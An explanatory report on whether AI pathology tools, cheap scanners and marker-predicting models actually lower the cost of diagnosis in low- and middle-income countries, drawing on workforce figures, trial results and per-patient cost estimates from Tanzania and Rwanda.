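# Cost and access arguments for AI diagnostics in low- and middle-income countries: who pays for labelled medical data and who benefits

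## What does AI do in pathology, and what do patients in poorer countries lack?

Pathology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from tissue, cells and body fluids. Most cancer diagnoses depend on it, because a scan or physical examination can find a lump but rarely shows what it is. A pathologist, a doctor with years of specialist training, usually examines the samples under a microscope. Computational pathology uses software, now mostly machine learning, to analyse digital images of tissue and cells.

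Researchers and companies often recommend AI pathology software for low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), those below the World Bank's high-income threshold. Pathologists are scarce there, and the software seems to supply part of their skill without the years of training. How much it helps depends on what it does and what patients lack. A woman in rural Kenya with a breast lump may have no pathologist nearby, no laboratory to prepare her biopsy, and no radiotherapy within reach if she has cancer. The argument for the software concerns underserved patients like her, who would otherwise get a late or poor-quality diagnosis, or none.

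### From biopsy to treatment

*Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a guide to pathology for computer scientists, describes how a tissue sample is prepared. A surgeon removes a small piece of a lump. Tissue starts to break down once it loses its blood supply, so staff fix it in a formaldehyde solution, which links its proteins together and holds the cells in shape. Too little fixing distorts the cells. A pathologist then inspects the specimen with the naked eye and chooses which parts to process. Technicians remove the water from those parts with alcohol and xylene, soak them in paraffin and set them in a block of wax firm enough to slice. They cut sections 2 to 5 thousandths of a millimetre thick and mount them on glass. The sections are almost transparent until they are stained. The standard stain, haematoxylin and eosin, turns cell nuclei blue-purple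 and most of the surrounding material pink.

The pathologist can now read the slide under a microscope or as a whole-slide image, a high-resolution digital scan of the entire slide. One image of a large sample can measure more than 100,000 pixels on each side and exceed 10 gigabytes. Either way, the pathologist starts at low magnification to see how the tissue is arranged, then zooms in on nuclei and dividing cells. Doubtful cases get further stains. In the report, the pathologist gives a diagnosis, states how certain it is and suggests any further tests. A clinician then has to reach the patient and refer her for treatment.

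| Step | Who does it | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Surgeon, doctor or nurse | Nothing |
| Fixing | Clinic or laboratory staff | Nothing |
| Choosing, embedding and cutting tissue | Pathologist and technicians | Nothing |
| Staining | Technicians, sometimes with a machine | Nothing, beyond correcting colours in the image later |
| Scanning | Technician with a scanner | Reject blurred or damaged images |
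| Reading | Pathologist | Outline tumours, count cells, measure stains, suggest a diagnosis, sort cases by urgency |
| Report | Pathologist | Draft text for a pathologist to check |
| Referral and treatment | Clinicians | Nothing to replace the care itself |

Software can therefore help only once a slide exists. Shepherd and Gordetsky (2025) point out in *Digital Pathology Allows for Global Second Opinions for Urologic Malignancies* that every form of telepathology, in which a distant specialist reads the slide on a screen, needs skilled staff on site to process the tissue and stain the slide. An algorithm needs the same staff and is more vulnerable to their mistakes. A pathologist who meets a folded or badly stained section can usually ask for a new one, but the algorithm has only the image. Dammak and colleagues warn that defects the laboratory considers a minor nuisance can make the model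 fail outright.

Some questions also cannot be answered from the image alone. Two bowel diseases can look the same under the microscope, and only the patient's history distinguishes them. A model cannot confirm that a surgeon removed a whole tumour if nobody sampled the edge of the specimen.

### How a model learns from slides

A label is the answer attached to an image for training or testing a model, such as a diagnosis, an outlined tumour or a laboratory result. Whole-slide images are too large for most models to process at once, so developers cut them into square tiles. How they then use the tiles depends on the kind of label.

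When the labels are outlined regions, a pathologist has drawn around the tumour on each training slide. The model predicts which parts of each tile are tumour, and the training program compares the prediction with the drawing and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. Over many tiles, the predictions get closer to the drawings. Outlining takes so much specialist labour that many research groups work on whatever diseases already have public datasets.

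A slide-level label is one answer for a whole slide, with no marking of where the disease lies. Developers can often take it from the existing pathology report. The difficulty is that a slide labelled "cancer" may consist mostly of normal tissue, so copying that label onto every tile would teach the model a great many falsehoods. The common remedy is multiple instance learning. A network that developers have trained beforehand turns each tile *k* into a list of numbers, *h*ₖ. In a widely used version, the model gives each tile a weight *a*ₖ, with the weights adding up to 1, and combines the tiles into one description of the slide:

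*z* = *a*₁*h*₁ + *a*₂*h*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*h*ₙ

The model predicts the diagnosis from *z*, and training adjusts the tile weights as it corrects the prediction. Tiles that help separate cancerous from healthy slides end up with large weights, even though nobody has marked them.

The network that describes the tiles is now often a pathology foundation model, a large model that developers train on many unlabelled slides and then adapt to particular tasks with few labels. Those labels still have to be correct. A hospital record may say "cancer" because of a different block of tissue from the same patient, so a slide that shows no cancer can enter the training set with the wrong label.

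Most AI work in pathology concerns tissue. Cytology is diagnosis from loose cells, such as those in a cervical smear. A health worker can spread the cells on glass and stain them without wax blocks or a cutting machine, which makes cytology attractive for small hospitals. But the images are harder to interpret. There may be few cells, or they may overlap at different depths so that no single focus shows them all, and the images don't show how the tissue was arranged. An abnormal smear also usually leads to a biopsy, which requires a tissue laboratory.

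*AI supported diagnostic innovations for impact in global women's health* (Linder, Nyirenda and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system in rural southern Kenya. Staff at primary-care hospitals collect, stain and digitise cervical smears and send the images over the mobile network. Software analyses them in the cloud, and a remote expert checks the findings. The turnaround was about 10 to 40 minutes. The system moves some work from scarce specialists to staff with less training, an approach called task shifting.

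### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well such a test works. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears.

Suppose 1,000 women have a smear test and 20 of them have a precancerous lesion. A model with 90% sensitivity flags 18 of the 20 and misses 2. If its specificity is also 90%, it clears 882 of the 980 healthy women and wrongly flags 98. All 116 women with a positive result need a further examination, though fewer than one in six has a lesion. Developers can lower the threshold to catch more lesions, but false alarms usually rise too. If specificity fell to 85%, the model would wrongly flag 147 healthy women. Where disease is rare and follow-up is scarce, specificity can matter as much as sensitivity, which is more widely advertised.

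### Who can get a test

Access to cervical screening is very unequal. According to estimates published in 2022, which Linder and colleagues still used in October 2025, 84% of women aged 30 to 49 in high-income countries had been screened at least once, compared with 11% in low-income countries and about a third worldwide. Many poorer countries rely on visual inspection, in which a nurse or other health worker dabs the cervix with acetic acid and looks for white patches. The result is immediate, but the test has low specificity. Smear tests tend to be available only in large referral hospitals, where results are slow and many women never return for them. Tests for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes most cervical cancers, perform well but are still largely unavailable because of cost, infrastructure and staffing.

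For pathology as a whole, Shepherd and Gordetsky cite an estimate that in 2017 only 26% of low-income countries had services available to the general public. In WHO's *Assessing national capacity for the prevention and control of noncommunicable diseases* (2023), which used a different measure, 85% of all countries reported in 2021 that pathology was "generally available" in the public sector, with availability rising with national income. Health ministries supplied the answers, and "generally available" meant reaching at least half of the patients in need, so a country could qualify even if nearly half of them went without a diagnosis.

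Figures like these combine shortages of people who read slides, laboratories that prepare them, and treatment after diagnosis. Software that reads slides addresses only the shortage of readers directly.

### People who read slides

Kenya has 1.38 pathologists per million people and Tanzania has 0.46, according to a 2019 survey that Linder and colleagues cite. The United States had 64 per million in 2022, according to *Trends in the China pathologist workforce From 2010 to 2022*. *Constant Demand, Patchy Supply* (Bychkov and Schubert, 2023) reports an average of 14 per million worldwide and under 3 in Africa, based on data from 2019 to 2022. Bychkov's figure for the United Kingdom is 23 per million, counting only histopathologists, who read tissue. On that measure, a pathologist in Kenya has to cover as many people as about 17 in the United Kingdom, and one in Tanzania as many as 50.

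Counts of pathologists are rough. *Number of pathologists in Germany* lists 12,839 in the United States in 2017, while the official number for 2019 was 21,292. The profession could not have grown that much in two years, so the difference must lie mostly in who counts as a pathologist. For Tanzania, Jagunmolu, Oyetola and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in neuropathology training in Sub-Saharan Africa*, cite one source with 15 pathologists for 38 million people (0.39 per million) and another, from 2020, with 35 for 58 million (0.60 per million). The 2019 rate falls between the two. Most countries in the region keep no formal register. Even so, differences in definition cannot explain a gap as wide as the one between the United States and Tanzania.

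Training will not close the gap in pathologists soon either. *Pathology and cancer in Africa* (2019) estimates that sub-Saharan Africa produces about 80 new pathologists a year and would need around 400 years to reach American and British ratios of pathologists to population. Even that looks optimistic, because 80 a year for 400 years would give a region of more than a billion people only 32,000 pathologists, even if none retired.

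Rich countries also report shortages. In a 2017 survey of histopathology departments in the United Kingdom, only 3% said they had enough staff to meet demand. The UK has an established service with a growing workload, whereas much of Africa has few pathologists, many of whom are not overloaded with slides. Michael Wilson, an American pathologist on the panel that Bychkov and Schubert interviewed, judged the average workload to be low in most of Africa, outside some cities, because weak health systems send pathologists so few samples. Joshua Kibera, who founded a pathology company in Nairobi, told them that many surgeons regard tissue diagnosis as a luxury. He estimated that even in Kenya 80% of samples are never collected or are thrown away. This is one practitioner's guess, but if it is roughly right, most of the missing diagnoses are lost before a pathologist or software could help.

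### Laboratories that make slides

WHO Africa's *Urgent action needed to reinforce breast cancer control measures in Africa* reports that only two countries in the region meet a standard of one pathology laboratory per 100,000 people. Breastcancer.org's *Urgent Changes Needed in Breast Cancer Screening and Care in Africa* names them as Cabo Verde and Seychelles, both small island states.

Pathologists abroad can read a hospital's slides as digital images, but the hospital still needs a laboratory to prepare them. Shepherd and Gordetsky describe a hospital in Tanguiéta, Benin, that opened a tissue laboratory in 2015 and sent images of its slides to pathologists abroad. An Italian hospital provided the building and equipment, and European pathologists trained the local technicians for nine months. Between 2016 and 2018 the service examined specimens from 1,593 patients and found cancer in 399,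 with an average wait of about 12 days. A similar project in Cameroon, which has 0.28 pathologists per million people, found volunteer readers in Austria, but power cuts delayed both tissue processing and image transmission.

Replacing the foreign readers with software does not solve these difficulties. In the East African cervical project the analysis worked, but Linder and colleagues report that unreliable supplies of reagents (the chemicals for staining), poor reagent quality and power interruptions limited both accuracy and capacity. Performance often dropped significantly with a new batch of stain, even though they had trained the algorithms on local data.

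### Treatment after the diagnosis

In WHO's 2021 survey, only 26% of low-income countries reported that radiotherapy was generally available, against at least 90% of high-income countries. Down To Earth's *Shortage of breast cancer screening facilities, oncology specialists in 42 African countries* reports that 27 of the 42 African countries WHO assessed have dedicated cancer centres and 37 have chemotherapy services. Where treatment exists, it may come late. The Pakistani newspaper The News, citing WHO's latest global cancer report, reported in 2026 that women in Pakistan wait an average of 111.5 days between a breast cancer diagnosis and the start of treatment. In many high-income countries the wait is two to four weeks. A model that cut the time needed to read a slide from a week to a minute would barely alter the Pakistani figure, because the wait is measured from diagnosis.

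Five-year survival from breast cancer is 87% in high-income countries and about 42% in low-income ones, according to the same WHO report, which the UN's cancer research agency helped to write (IARC, 2026). Late diagnosis and lack of treatment both contribute to the gap, but these figures don't show how much each contributes.

Limited treatment capacity also affects diagnosis. Linder and colleagues observed that it influenced where staff in their study areas set the threshold for intervening, and that the focus was on high-grade lesions and cancers. A more sensitive model would have found more of the milder lesions, but local clinics had little capacity to treat the women who had them.

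## Why are AI pathology tools argued to be cheaper and easier to use in poorer countries?

Software can take over only the reading of slides. Its advocates argue that it can do so at such low cost, and with so little skill on site, that poorer countries stand to gain the most. Their case has four premises:

1. Once a model exists, reading one more slide costs almost nothing.
2. Cheap hardware can replace expensive scanners and servers.
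3. A model can predict from a routinely stained slide what now takes a costly molecular or antibody test.
4. Staff with less training than a pathologist can run the tool.

A hospital needs more than one of these advantages. A model that costs a fraction of a cent to run is no use if the hospital cannot digitize its slides, and a $300 scanner saves little if only a pathologist can operate it.

### The cost of one more slide

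A pathologist spends about as long on the thousandth slide as on the first. With software, most of the spending comes at the start. If a hospital pays *F* for equipment, reads *N* slides before the equipment wears out, and pays *c* for the computing on each slide, then

average cost per slide = *F*/*N* + *c*

As the argument claims, the computing cost per slide, *c*, is close to zero, even for large models. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology*, estimate that Virchow2, a leading pathology foundation model, uses 61.39 kilowatt-hours of electricity to process 3,000 slides on desktop graphics cards. That is about 0.02 kilowatt-hours a slide, or less than half a US cent if electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Their budget comparison implies a price of about $1,000 for each card. A card that processed 17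 slides an hour, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would process roughly 100,000 slides in three years, which adds about one cent per slide.

This is the cost of computing, and a company that sells its software by the slide can charge the hospital far more. Computing is also the smallest part of the bill. *BlurryScope enables compact, cost-effective scanning microscopy for HER2 scoring using deep learning* (Fanous, Seybold and colleagues, 2025) gives the price of a standard slide scanner as $70,000 to $300,000. Over 100,000 slides, the cheapest of these would cost 70 cents a slide. Over the 1,593 patients of the tissue laboratory in Tanguiéta, the same scanner would cost $44 a patient, not including repairs or the pay of a technician to load it.

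So the premise is true but helps small hospitals least, because their *N* is small. *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* (2026), a review, describes image-based markers as cost-effective "once digital workflows are in place", which is a necessary condition. Most of the hospitals that the argument concerns don't have these workflows, so much depends on reducing *F*.

### Cheaper scanners and microscopes

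Some options fall between a full scanner and a bare microscope. According to Zehra, Marino and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Histology Slide Digitization Workflows for Low-Resource Settings*, an automatic scanner that takes one slide at a time costs about $14,000. Commercial software that joins images together while someone moves the slide by hand costs over $3,500, plus at least $6,500 for the good microscope, camera and powerful computer it needs. Several research groups have tried to get the price below $700.

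Choudhury, Dolezal and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a low-cost, open-source, locally manufactured workstation and computational pipeline*, built a complete workstation for $230. Their April 2023 preprint, *Validating a low-cost, open-source, locally manufactured workstation and computational pipeline*, describes the design. The microscope had a 3D-printed body and a $30 camera. A Raspberry Pi, a small $35 computer, captured the images and ran the models. The team compared the workstation with a setup that used a $200,000 scanner and a $3,000 graphics card.

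The researchers trained one model on 472 public slides of head and neck cancer to predict whether a tumour was HPV-positive, and another on 941 slides of lung cancer to tell two types apart. For each task, they then imaged ten slides from the University of Chicago's hospital, five of each class, on both machines. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. In the preprint, the HPV model reached 0.92 on the scanner's images and 1.00 on the cheap microscope's, and the lung model reached 1.0 on both. The published study added a breast cancer task and reported AUCs of 0.84 for HPV status, 1.0 for lung and 0.80 for breast, which the researchers judged comparable with standard equipment.

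With five patients in each class there are only 25 pairs to compare, so the difference between 0.92 and 1.00 is two pairs. The choice of images matters more than the small sample. In the preprint, the cheap microscope could not capture a whole slide, so the team photographed five regions on each slide that they already knew contained strongly predictive features. The experiment therefore showed that blurred, discoloured images can be good enough for a model when an expert has chosen the regions to photograph, but a hospital without a pathologist has nobody to choose them. All three tasks also involve classifying tumours already diagnosed as cancer, whereas an underserved patient first needs to know whether she has cancer.

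The $35 computer was a smaller obstacle. It took about 15 minutes to analyse a typical whole-slide image and needed a fan to stop it overheating, but a small laboratory could tolerate both limitations.

The 3D-printed body came from the OpenFlexure microscope, a free design that anyone may print and modify. Choudhury and colleagues left out its motors, but the full version moves the slide, focuses and joins the images automatically. Joe Knapper, one of its developers, says in *Telepathology for Everybody* (Bristow, 2024) that the parts typically cost less than $300 and that he can assemble one in about two hours. NLnet, one of the project's funders, gives a slightly higher estimate of about 400 euros on its *OpenFlexure* page. The microscope is slower than a commercial scanner, but at this price a laboratory could run several side by side. When Knapper's team built microscopes in Tanzania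 and Rwanda, they found that some parts were not sold in some countries and had to come from neighbouring ones.

People in more than 70 countries are exploring uses for the microscope, according to the CAP Foundation, a charity of American pathologists, but the evidence on diagnosis is limited. Daniel Rosen, a pathologist who tested it on oesophageal biopsies in Brazil, reported high agreement among pathologists on precancerous changes in the second part of The Pathologist's *Telepathology for Everybody*. In January 2024, with funding from the foundation, he and two colleagues installed four of the microscopes in a hospital in Butare, Rwanda, and assessed them against American professional standards. OpenFlexure's *Automated Pathology Imaging* still lists the results as publications in progress.

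The $300 also covers parts, not a certified medical device. OpenFlexure's *Medical Certification FAQ* explains that regulators certify a particular manufacturer's product, never a design, because a good design can be badly assembled. The manufacturer has to document its quality control and risk management and accept liability for what it sells, and the price of a certified microscope will have to cover these costs. OpenFlexure is working with Bongo Tech & Research Labs, a company in Dar es Salaam that could become the legal manufacturer in Tanzania.

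Fanous and colleagues built BlurryScope, a slide scanner whose components cost $450 to $650. It photographs the slide while moving it at 5 millimetres a second, whereas a standard scanner stops for each photograph, and a model trained on blurred images analyses the results. It covers about 2.7 square millimetres a second, within the range of commercial scanners. The team used it to grade breast tumours for HER2, a protein that some cancer drugs target, on slides already stained with the HER2 antibody. In samples from 284 patients, it assigned the correct one of four grades 79.3% of the time, after setting aside about 15% of samples as too uncertain. That was 8 or 9 percentage points below what a similar model had achieved with a standard scanner. The team suggests using BlurryScope for narrow tasks and for sorting cases, not as a replacement for standard scanners.

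Zehra and colleagues' method, part of an open software project called DeepLIIF, uses a $200 microscope with a built-in camera and no motors. A pathologist films the slide at low magnification (10×), moving across it row by row and pausing for a second at each position, which takes 2 to 8 minutes. Software then picks out the still frames and joins them into one image, which takes another 5 to 10 minutes. Finally, a neural network trained on pairs of video and scanner images of the same tissue sharpens the image and enlarges it to the equivalent of 40×.

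The researchers tested this on skin biopsies from 12 patients in Pakistan with cutaneous leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease that few pathologists there can diagnose from a slide. Six of the biopsies also had scanner images, and they used two of these to train the network and four to test it. A pathologist marked signs of the disease on the resulting images, but they did not measure how often diagnoses made from the images would be right. This matters because the parasites are usually visible only at 40×, and the camera filmed at 10×. The network fills in the missing detail from what it learned on two slides, so it could add a convincing speck where there was no parasite or erase a real one. The images also had obvious flaws at the edges of the tissue. These risks may be tolerable for teaching or for a first look by a distant colleague.

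Cervical smears need a different microscope because the cells on a conventional smear cover an area of about 50 by 25 millimetres, more than the OpenFlexure microscope can scan. Ocampo-López-Escalera, Ochoa-Díaz-López and colleagues (2025), in *A low-cost platform for automated cervical cytology*, designed one in Chiapas, the poorest state in Mexico, after visiting rural health centres. It scans the full area, costs less than $500 to produce, and runs its own analysis on a Raspberry Pi with a touch-screen. It can resolve details as small as 0.63 thousandths of a millimetre, fine enough to show the spots inside a cell nucleus that help to identify a lesion.

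The team collected nearly 2,000 images from more than 350 smears and trained several small networks to separate normal images from abnormal ones. The best network had a sensitivity of 97.95% and a specificity of 88.72% on the test images. Each image was one field of view that a specialist had picked out as a good example, so these rates apply to fields, not to women. A whole smear has many fields. Even if a healthy woman's smear had only 100, the software would wrongly flag about 11 of them at that specificity. Almost every healthy woman would then test positive unless the software had a rule for how many flagged fields, and how abnormal, make a smear positive. The study did not test such a rule.

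These projects show that a camera, motors and a small computer can cost a few hundred dollars or less, but none has yet shown that a cheap machine can match a standard scanner across the whole tissue section on an unselected slide from an ordinary laboratory.

### LitePath and smaller models

The computer is the other expensive item. Pathology foundation models have hundreds of millions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and a slide can contain tens of thousands of tiles. Cai and colleagues designed LitePath to reduce both the model's size and the number of tiles it has to process in full.

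They shrank the model by distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate larger "teachers". They used three teachers, Virchow2, H-Optimus-1 and UNI2, each of which turns a tile into a list of numbers (*t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃). The student produces its own list, *h*, and three converters, *p*₁ to *p*₃, translate it into each teacher's format. Training reduces the total difference:

*L* = *α*|*p*₁(*h*) − *t*₁| + *β*|*p*₂(*h*) − *t*₂| + *γ*|*p*₃(*h*) − *t*₃|

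The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* set how much each teacher counts. Nobody has to label the tiles, because the teachers' outputs serve as the answers. The team used 190 million tiles from 72,280 public slides.

The second saving comes from skipping most tiles after the first layer of the student network, which takes little computation and processes every tile. A small scoring network then predicts which tiles would receive large weights in the final diagnosis. LitePath takes an evenly spaced sample of tiles, adds the highest-scoring ones where the task needs them, and sends only those through the remaining layers. In the speed test it kept 1,000 of 30,000 tiles. The evenly spaced sample reduces the risk of missing important areas when the scores are wrong, and the scores help find small tumours that fall between the sampled tiles.

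| | Virchow2 | LitePath |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 631 million | 22.5 million |
| Slide equivalents an hour, desktop graphics card | 17.1 | 645 |
| Slide equivalents an hour, $249 device | 1.99 | 208 |
| Electricity for 3,000 slide equivalents | 61.39 kWh (desktop card) | 0.36 kWh ($249 device) |

The $249 device is an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small computer that draws at most 25 watts. A "slide equivalent" is a dummy slide of 30,000 computer-generated tiles, so the test timed the network's calculations but left out opening a file of several gigabytes and cutting it into tiles. Cai and colleagues expect those steps to take a larger share of the time now that the calculations are so fast. A real hospital would therefore probably process fewer than 208 slides an hour.

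The accuracy tests used 17,837 slides from 9,977 patients at nine hospitals, covering lung, breast, stomach and bowel cancer. Across the 37 sets of patients where the task was to classify cases, LitePath's macro-AUC (the AUC averaged over the classes) was 99.71% of Virchow2's. LitePath also had the best average rank of 22 models, 6.56 against 6.58 for the runner-up, though it ranked ninth on lung cancer.

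The 99.71% figure is the student network's score as a share of the larger model's, not an accuracy. The student's macro-AUC averaged about 0.83, and random guessing would score 0.5, or about 60% of that. The result is good evidence that the small model does nearly as well as the large one, but it is not evidence that either does well enough to guide treatment. No pathologist would attempt some of the tasks from the same slide, such as predicting from a breast tumour whether cancer has reached the lymph nodes. When the team ran the finished model on new lung cancer patients at one hospital between April and August 2025, its macro-AUC for six subtypes was 0.81, compared with 0.88 in earlier patients from the same hospital, although the mix of subtypes had changed.

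The gain in speed also matters less to a small clinic than to a large hospital. Cai and colleagues used a large hospital with 3,000 slides a day as their benchmark, whereas the laboratory in Tanguiéta saw one or two patients a day. Virchow2 processes two slides an hour on the same $249 device, so it could have kept up during working hours. LitePath would have given each answer in under half a minute, which could help while a patient waits or a surgeon is operating. But the clinic would still have needed a scanner, which costs hundreds of times as much as the computer. Busy regional hospitals that already scan their slides but cannot afford a room of graphics cards have the most to gain.

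### Predicting a molecular test from a routine slide

To choose a cancer treatment, an oncologist often needs to know the tumour's markers, which are features that indicate whether a drug is likely to work. Laboratories find these with antibody stains or by analysing the tumour's DNA. According to *Virtual immunohistochemistry for ER and PR prediction in breast cancer histopathology* (2026), antibody staining requires special reagents, calibrated equipment and trained technicians. These are scarce in poorer countries. If a marker changes the look of the tissue, even slightly, a model might detect it in the pink and blue slide that the laboratory makes anyway.

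Researchers have tested this thoroughly for EGFR, a gene mutated in some lung adenocarcinomas, the most common form of lung cancer. Patients with the mutation do better if their first treatment is a drug that blocks the EGFR protein. Full DNA sequencing takes two to three weeks, so some hospitals run a rapid test first, but that test uses up part of a very small biopsy.

In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer*, Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025) adapted a foundation model to predict EGFR mutations, using 5,174 slides from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The model reached an AUC of 0.87 on slides from other institutions, and 0.89 when they then ran it in real time alongside normal care, without letting the results affect any patient.

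The team proposed using the AI tool to replace only some of the rapid tests. Patients who score below a low threshold count as negative, those who score above a high threshold count as positive, and both groups skip the rapid test. Everyone in between has it. The team chose thresholds at which the combined procedure would be no worse than the rapid test alone, which misses about 8% of mutations. Hospitals would run 25% fewer rapid tests with the most cautious setting and 43% fewer with the least cautious. Patients who screen positive still need sequencing.

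In *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction*, Rakaee, Nassar and colleagues (2026) independently tested the model on 1,759 patients in Boston and 339 in Europe, and found AUCs of 0.83 and 0.81 respectively. Among the Boston patients of Asian ancestry, the AUC was only 0.68. A rival model, DeepGEM, scored 0.52 in that group, barely better than guessing, even though its developers had trained it on Chinese patients. The group had fewer than 100 people, so the first model's true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.78, but that whole range is below its result for the Boston patients overall.

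With two thresholds, Rakaee and colleagues could avoid up to 57% of rapid tests in Boston, with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 99%. Of the patients whom the procedure declared negative, 95% did not have the mutation, but that figure depends on how common the mutation is. About a quarter of the Boston patients had it. Among 1,000 such patients, the procedure would miss 40 of the 250 with the mutation, and about one in 20 negative results would be wrong. In Asian populations the mutation occurs in 47 to 51% of these cancers, according to *Deep Learning Predicts EGFR Mutation Status from Histology Images* (2025). If half of 1,000 patients had it, the procedure would miss 80, and about one in seven negative results would be wrong. This assumes that the model is as accurate in Asia as in Boston, which the results for Asian patients give reason to doubt.

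A prediction can therefore replace a test only for patients whose scores fall in a range where the model has been shown, in similar patients, to be wrong no more often than the test. For other patients, it can at most be used to decide who gets tested, or who gets tested first. Even then the savings may be modest, because if 57% of patients still need the rapid test, the hospital has to own the machine, stock cartridges and keep someone trained to use it. It buys fewer cartridges, but the cost of the machine is spread over fewer patients.

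Where no test is available, even a weaker predictive model might be worth having. Oestrogen-receptor status in breast cancer is a plausible candidate for prediction because it determines whether hormone treatment can work and shows up fairly well in the tissue. Polit, Bahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology*, found AUCs of 0.89 to 0.97 for oestrogen-receptor status in published studies, against 0.70 to 0.90 for HER2. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.885 for its best model. About 90% of the tumours this model classified as positive were positive, and the study suggests that such predictions could help where antibody staining is not routinely available.

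The 90% needs to be compared with the result of using no model. If three-quarters of the women in a clinic have receptor-positive tumours, a doctor who gave all of them hormone treatment would be right 75% of the time. Using the model would spare some women a useless drug, but those it wrongly classified as negative would miss out on an effective one. Whether this is a good trade depends on how many women fall into each group and what else the clinic can offer them, so the 90% alone is not enough to decide. Polit and colleagues recommend using such models to support a pathologist's judgement, not to replace it.

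Partial replacement looks more realistic for OncotypeDX, an expensive 21-gene test that guides chemotherapy decisions in early breast cancer. *Prediction of OncotypeDX recurrence score using hematoxylin and eosin-stained whole slide images* (2026) describes a model that classed 22% of patients in one outside group and 16% in another as low-risk, and was correct for 96 or 97% of them. Those patients could perhaps do without the test, but the remaining four-fifths would still need it, and would be no better off in a country where almost nobody can pay for it.

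### Staff with less training

Operating a scanner takes less skill than reading a slide, so the last premise is reasonable for the imaging step. How far it holds depends on how much judgement the device requires of its user. Knapper told the CAP Foundation that the OpenFlexure microscope needs no specialised training, and when a machine scans the whole sample by itself, the operator doesn't have to choose where to look. With the cheaper devices, someone still does. Experts selected the regions for the Chicago workstation and the fields for the Mexican networks, and Zehra and colleagues had pathologists film the slides.

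*An AI‑enabled, microscope‑integrated tool for decentralizing breast cancer diagnosis in Uganda* (García del Barrio Cervera, Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes how health workers used Ekyaalo, a smartphone application with optical parts that fit an ordinary microscope. The user photographs selected areas of a sample of cells from a breast lump, the software analyses the images, and a pathologist elsewhere reviews them. Staff at two large referral hospitals gave the first version an average of 77 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which counts as good. A second version, with a camera in the eyepiece, scored 67 across 11 urban and rural facilities. The device and the setting both changed between the two trials, so the drop has no single clear cause, but the researchers link it to users in rural areas finding the device more complex.

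Users at the first two hospitals photographed about six areas per sample on average, though the number varied widely. If none of these areas contains the cancer, neither the software nor the distant pathologist can find it, and users asked for a way to capture the whole slide. They also complained that fitting the device to the laboratories' shared microscopes interrupted other work and that the quality of the slides varied.

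Taking the image is easier to delegate to non-specialists than acting on the result. About 80% of participants in the second Ugandan trial had little confidence in acting on the software's output unless a pathologist confirmed it. The cervical system in Kenya also involves a remote expert, and Ocampo-López-Escalera and colleagues note that the commercial ThinPrep and FocalPoint machines, which US regulators approved for screening smears, still require human supervision. In these cases, the software shortens the specialist's work and lets her do it remotely. That can help a small number of pathologists serve more patients, but it helps much less in a country with almost none.

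In a trial of LitePath, less experienced pathologists gained more from the model's help but were also misled by it more often. Cai and colleagues asked two junior and two senior pathologists to decide whether 120 lung tumours had started in the lung or spread there from elsewhere. Each pathologist judged every case with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. With it, the juniors' accuracy rose from about 78% to 92%, close to that of the seniors working unaided, while the seniors gained 4 or 5 percentage points. All four were also about 11 to 14% faster. However, one junior changed nine correct answers to wrong ones and the other changed eight, compared with two for each senior. Even the juniors were pathologists, so it remains unknown how well a nurse or laboratory technician would do with the same help.

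## What does a diagnosis cost once everything around the software is counted?

The total cost of a diagnosis is everything a health service spends to deliver it. Besides the software, this includes taking the sample, preparing and scanning the slide, storing and sending the image, electricity, repairs, licences, training, the people who check the result, and any confirmatory test. Running a model costs about a cent a slide. Whether that makes a diagnosis cheaper depends on how much it cost to read a slide before, and on what a hospital has to buy before software can read it instead.

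### The cost of reading a slide

*Diagnosing Burkitt Lymphoma in Sub-Saharan Africa by Sequencing of Circulating Tumor DNA* (Morrell, Tungu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of diagnosing this fast-growing childhood cancer at Muhimbili National Hospital in Dar es Salaam. The estimate includes the staff time, supplies and equipment for each step, with donated items counted at their market price. *Breast cancer molecular diagnostics in Rwanda* (Erfani, Gaga and colleagues, 2022) uses much the same method for breast cancer at the hospital in Butaro.

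| Cost per patient | Burkitt lymphoma, Tanzania (2024 prices) | Breast cancer, Rwanda (2021 prices) |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | $72.29 (the hospital's own estimate) | Spread over the rows below |
| Staff | $33.25 | $24.85 |
| Supplies | $52.79 | $100.72 |
| Equipment | $7.89 | $6.85, with power and building |
| Overheads | $18.79 | $5.86 |
| Total | $185.01 | $138.29 |

In Tanzania, interpretation and reporting cost $11.25, mostly for the time of three pathologists. Free software that replaced all three would have cut the total cost of a diagnosis by about 6%. Removing all staff not involved in the biopsy, including technicians, would have cut it by 18%. Most of the money went to the biopsy and staining, especially the antibody stains.

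The Rwandan figures are similar. Preparing the routine slide and making a diagnosis from it cost $13.55, including $3.33 for staff. Antibody tests for the three markers that guide breast cancer treatment cost another $67.33, nearly all of it for supplies. Software that predicts those markers from the routine slide could therefore save far more than software that only reads the slide, if doctors could trust the predictions.

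It would compete, though, with STRAT4, a cartridge that measures the same markers as the antibody tests, but chemically. STRAT4 runs on GeneXpert machines, which many African hospitals already own for tuberculosis and HIV testing. Erfani and colleagues estimated that it would cost $60.00 a patient and found that it needed 13 minutes of staff time, compared with 33 for the antibody tests. They assumed a cartridge price of $50 because STRAT4 was not yet on sale in the region.

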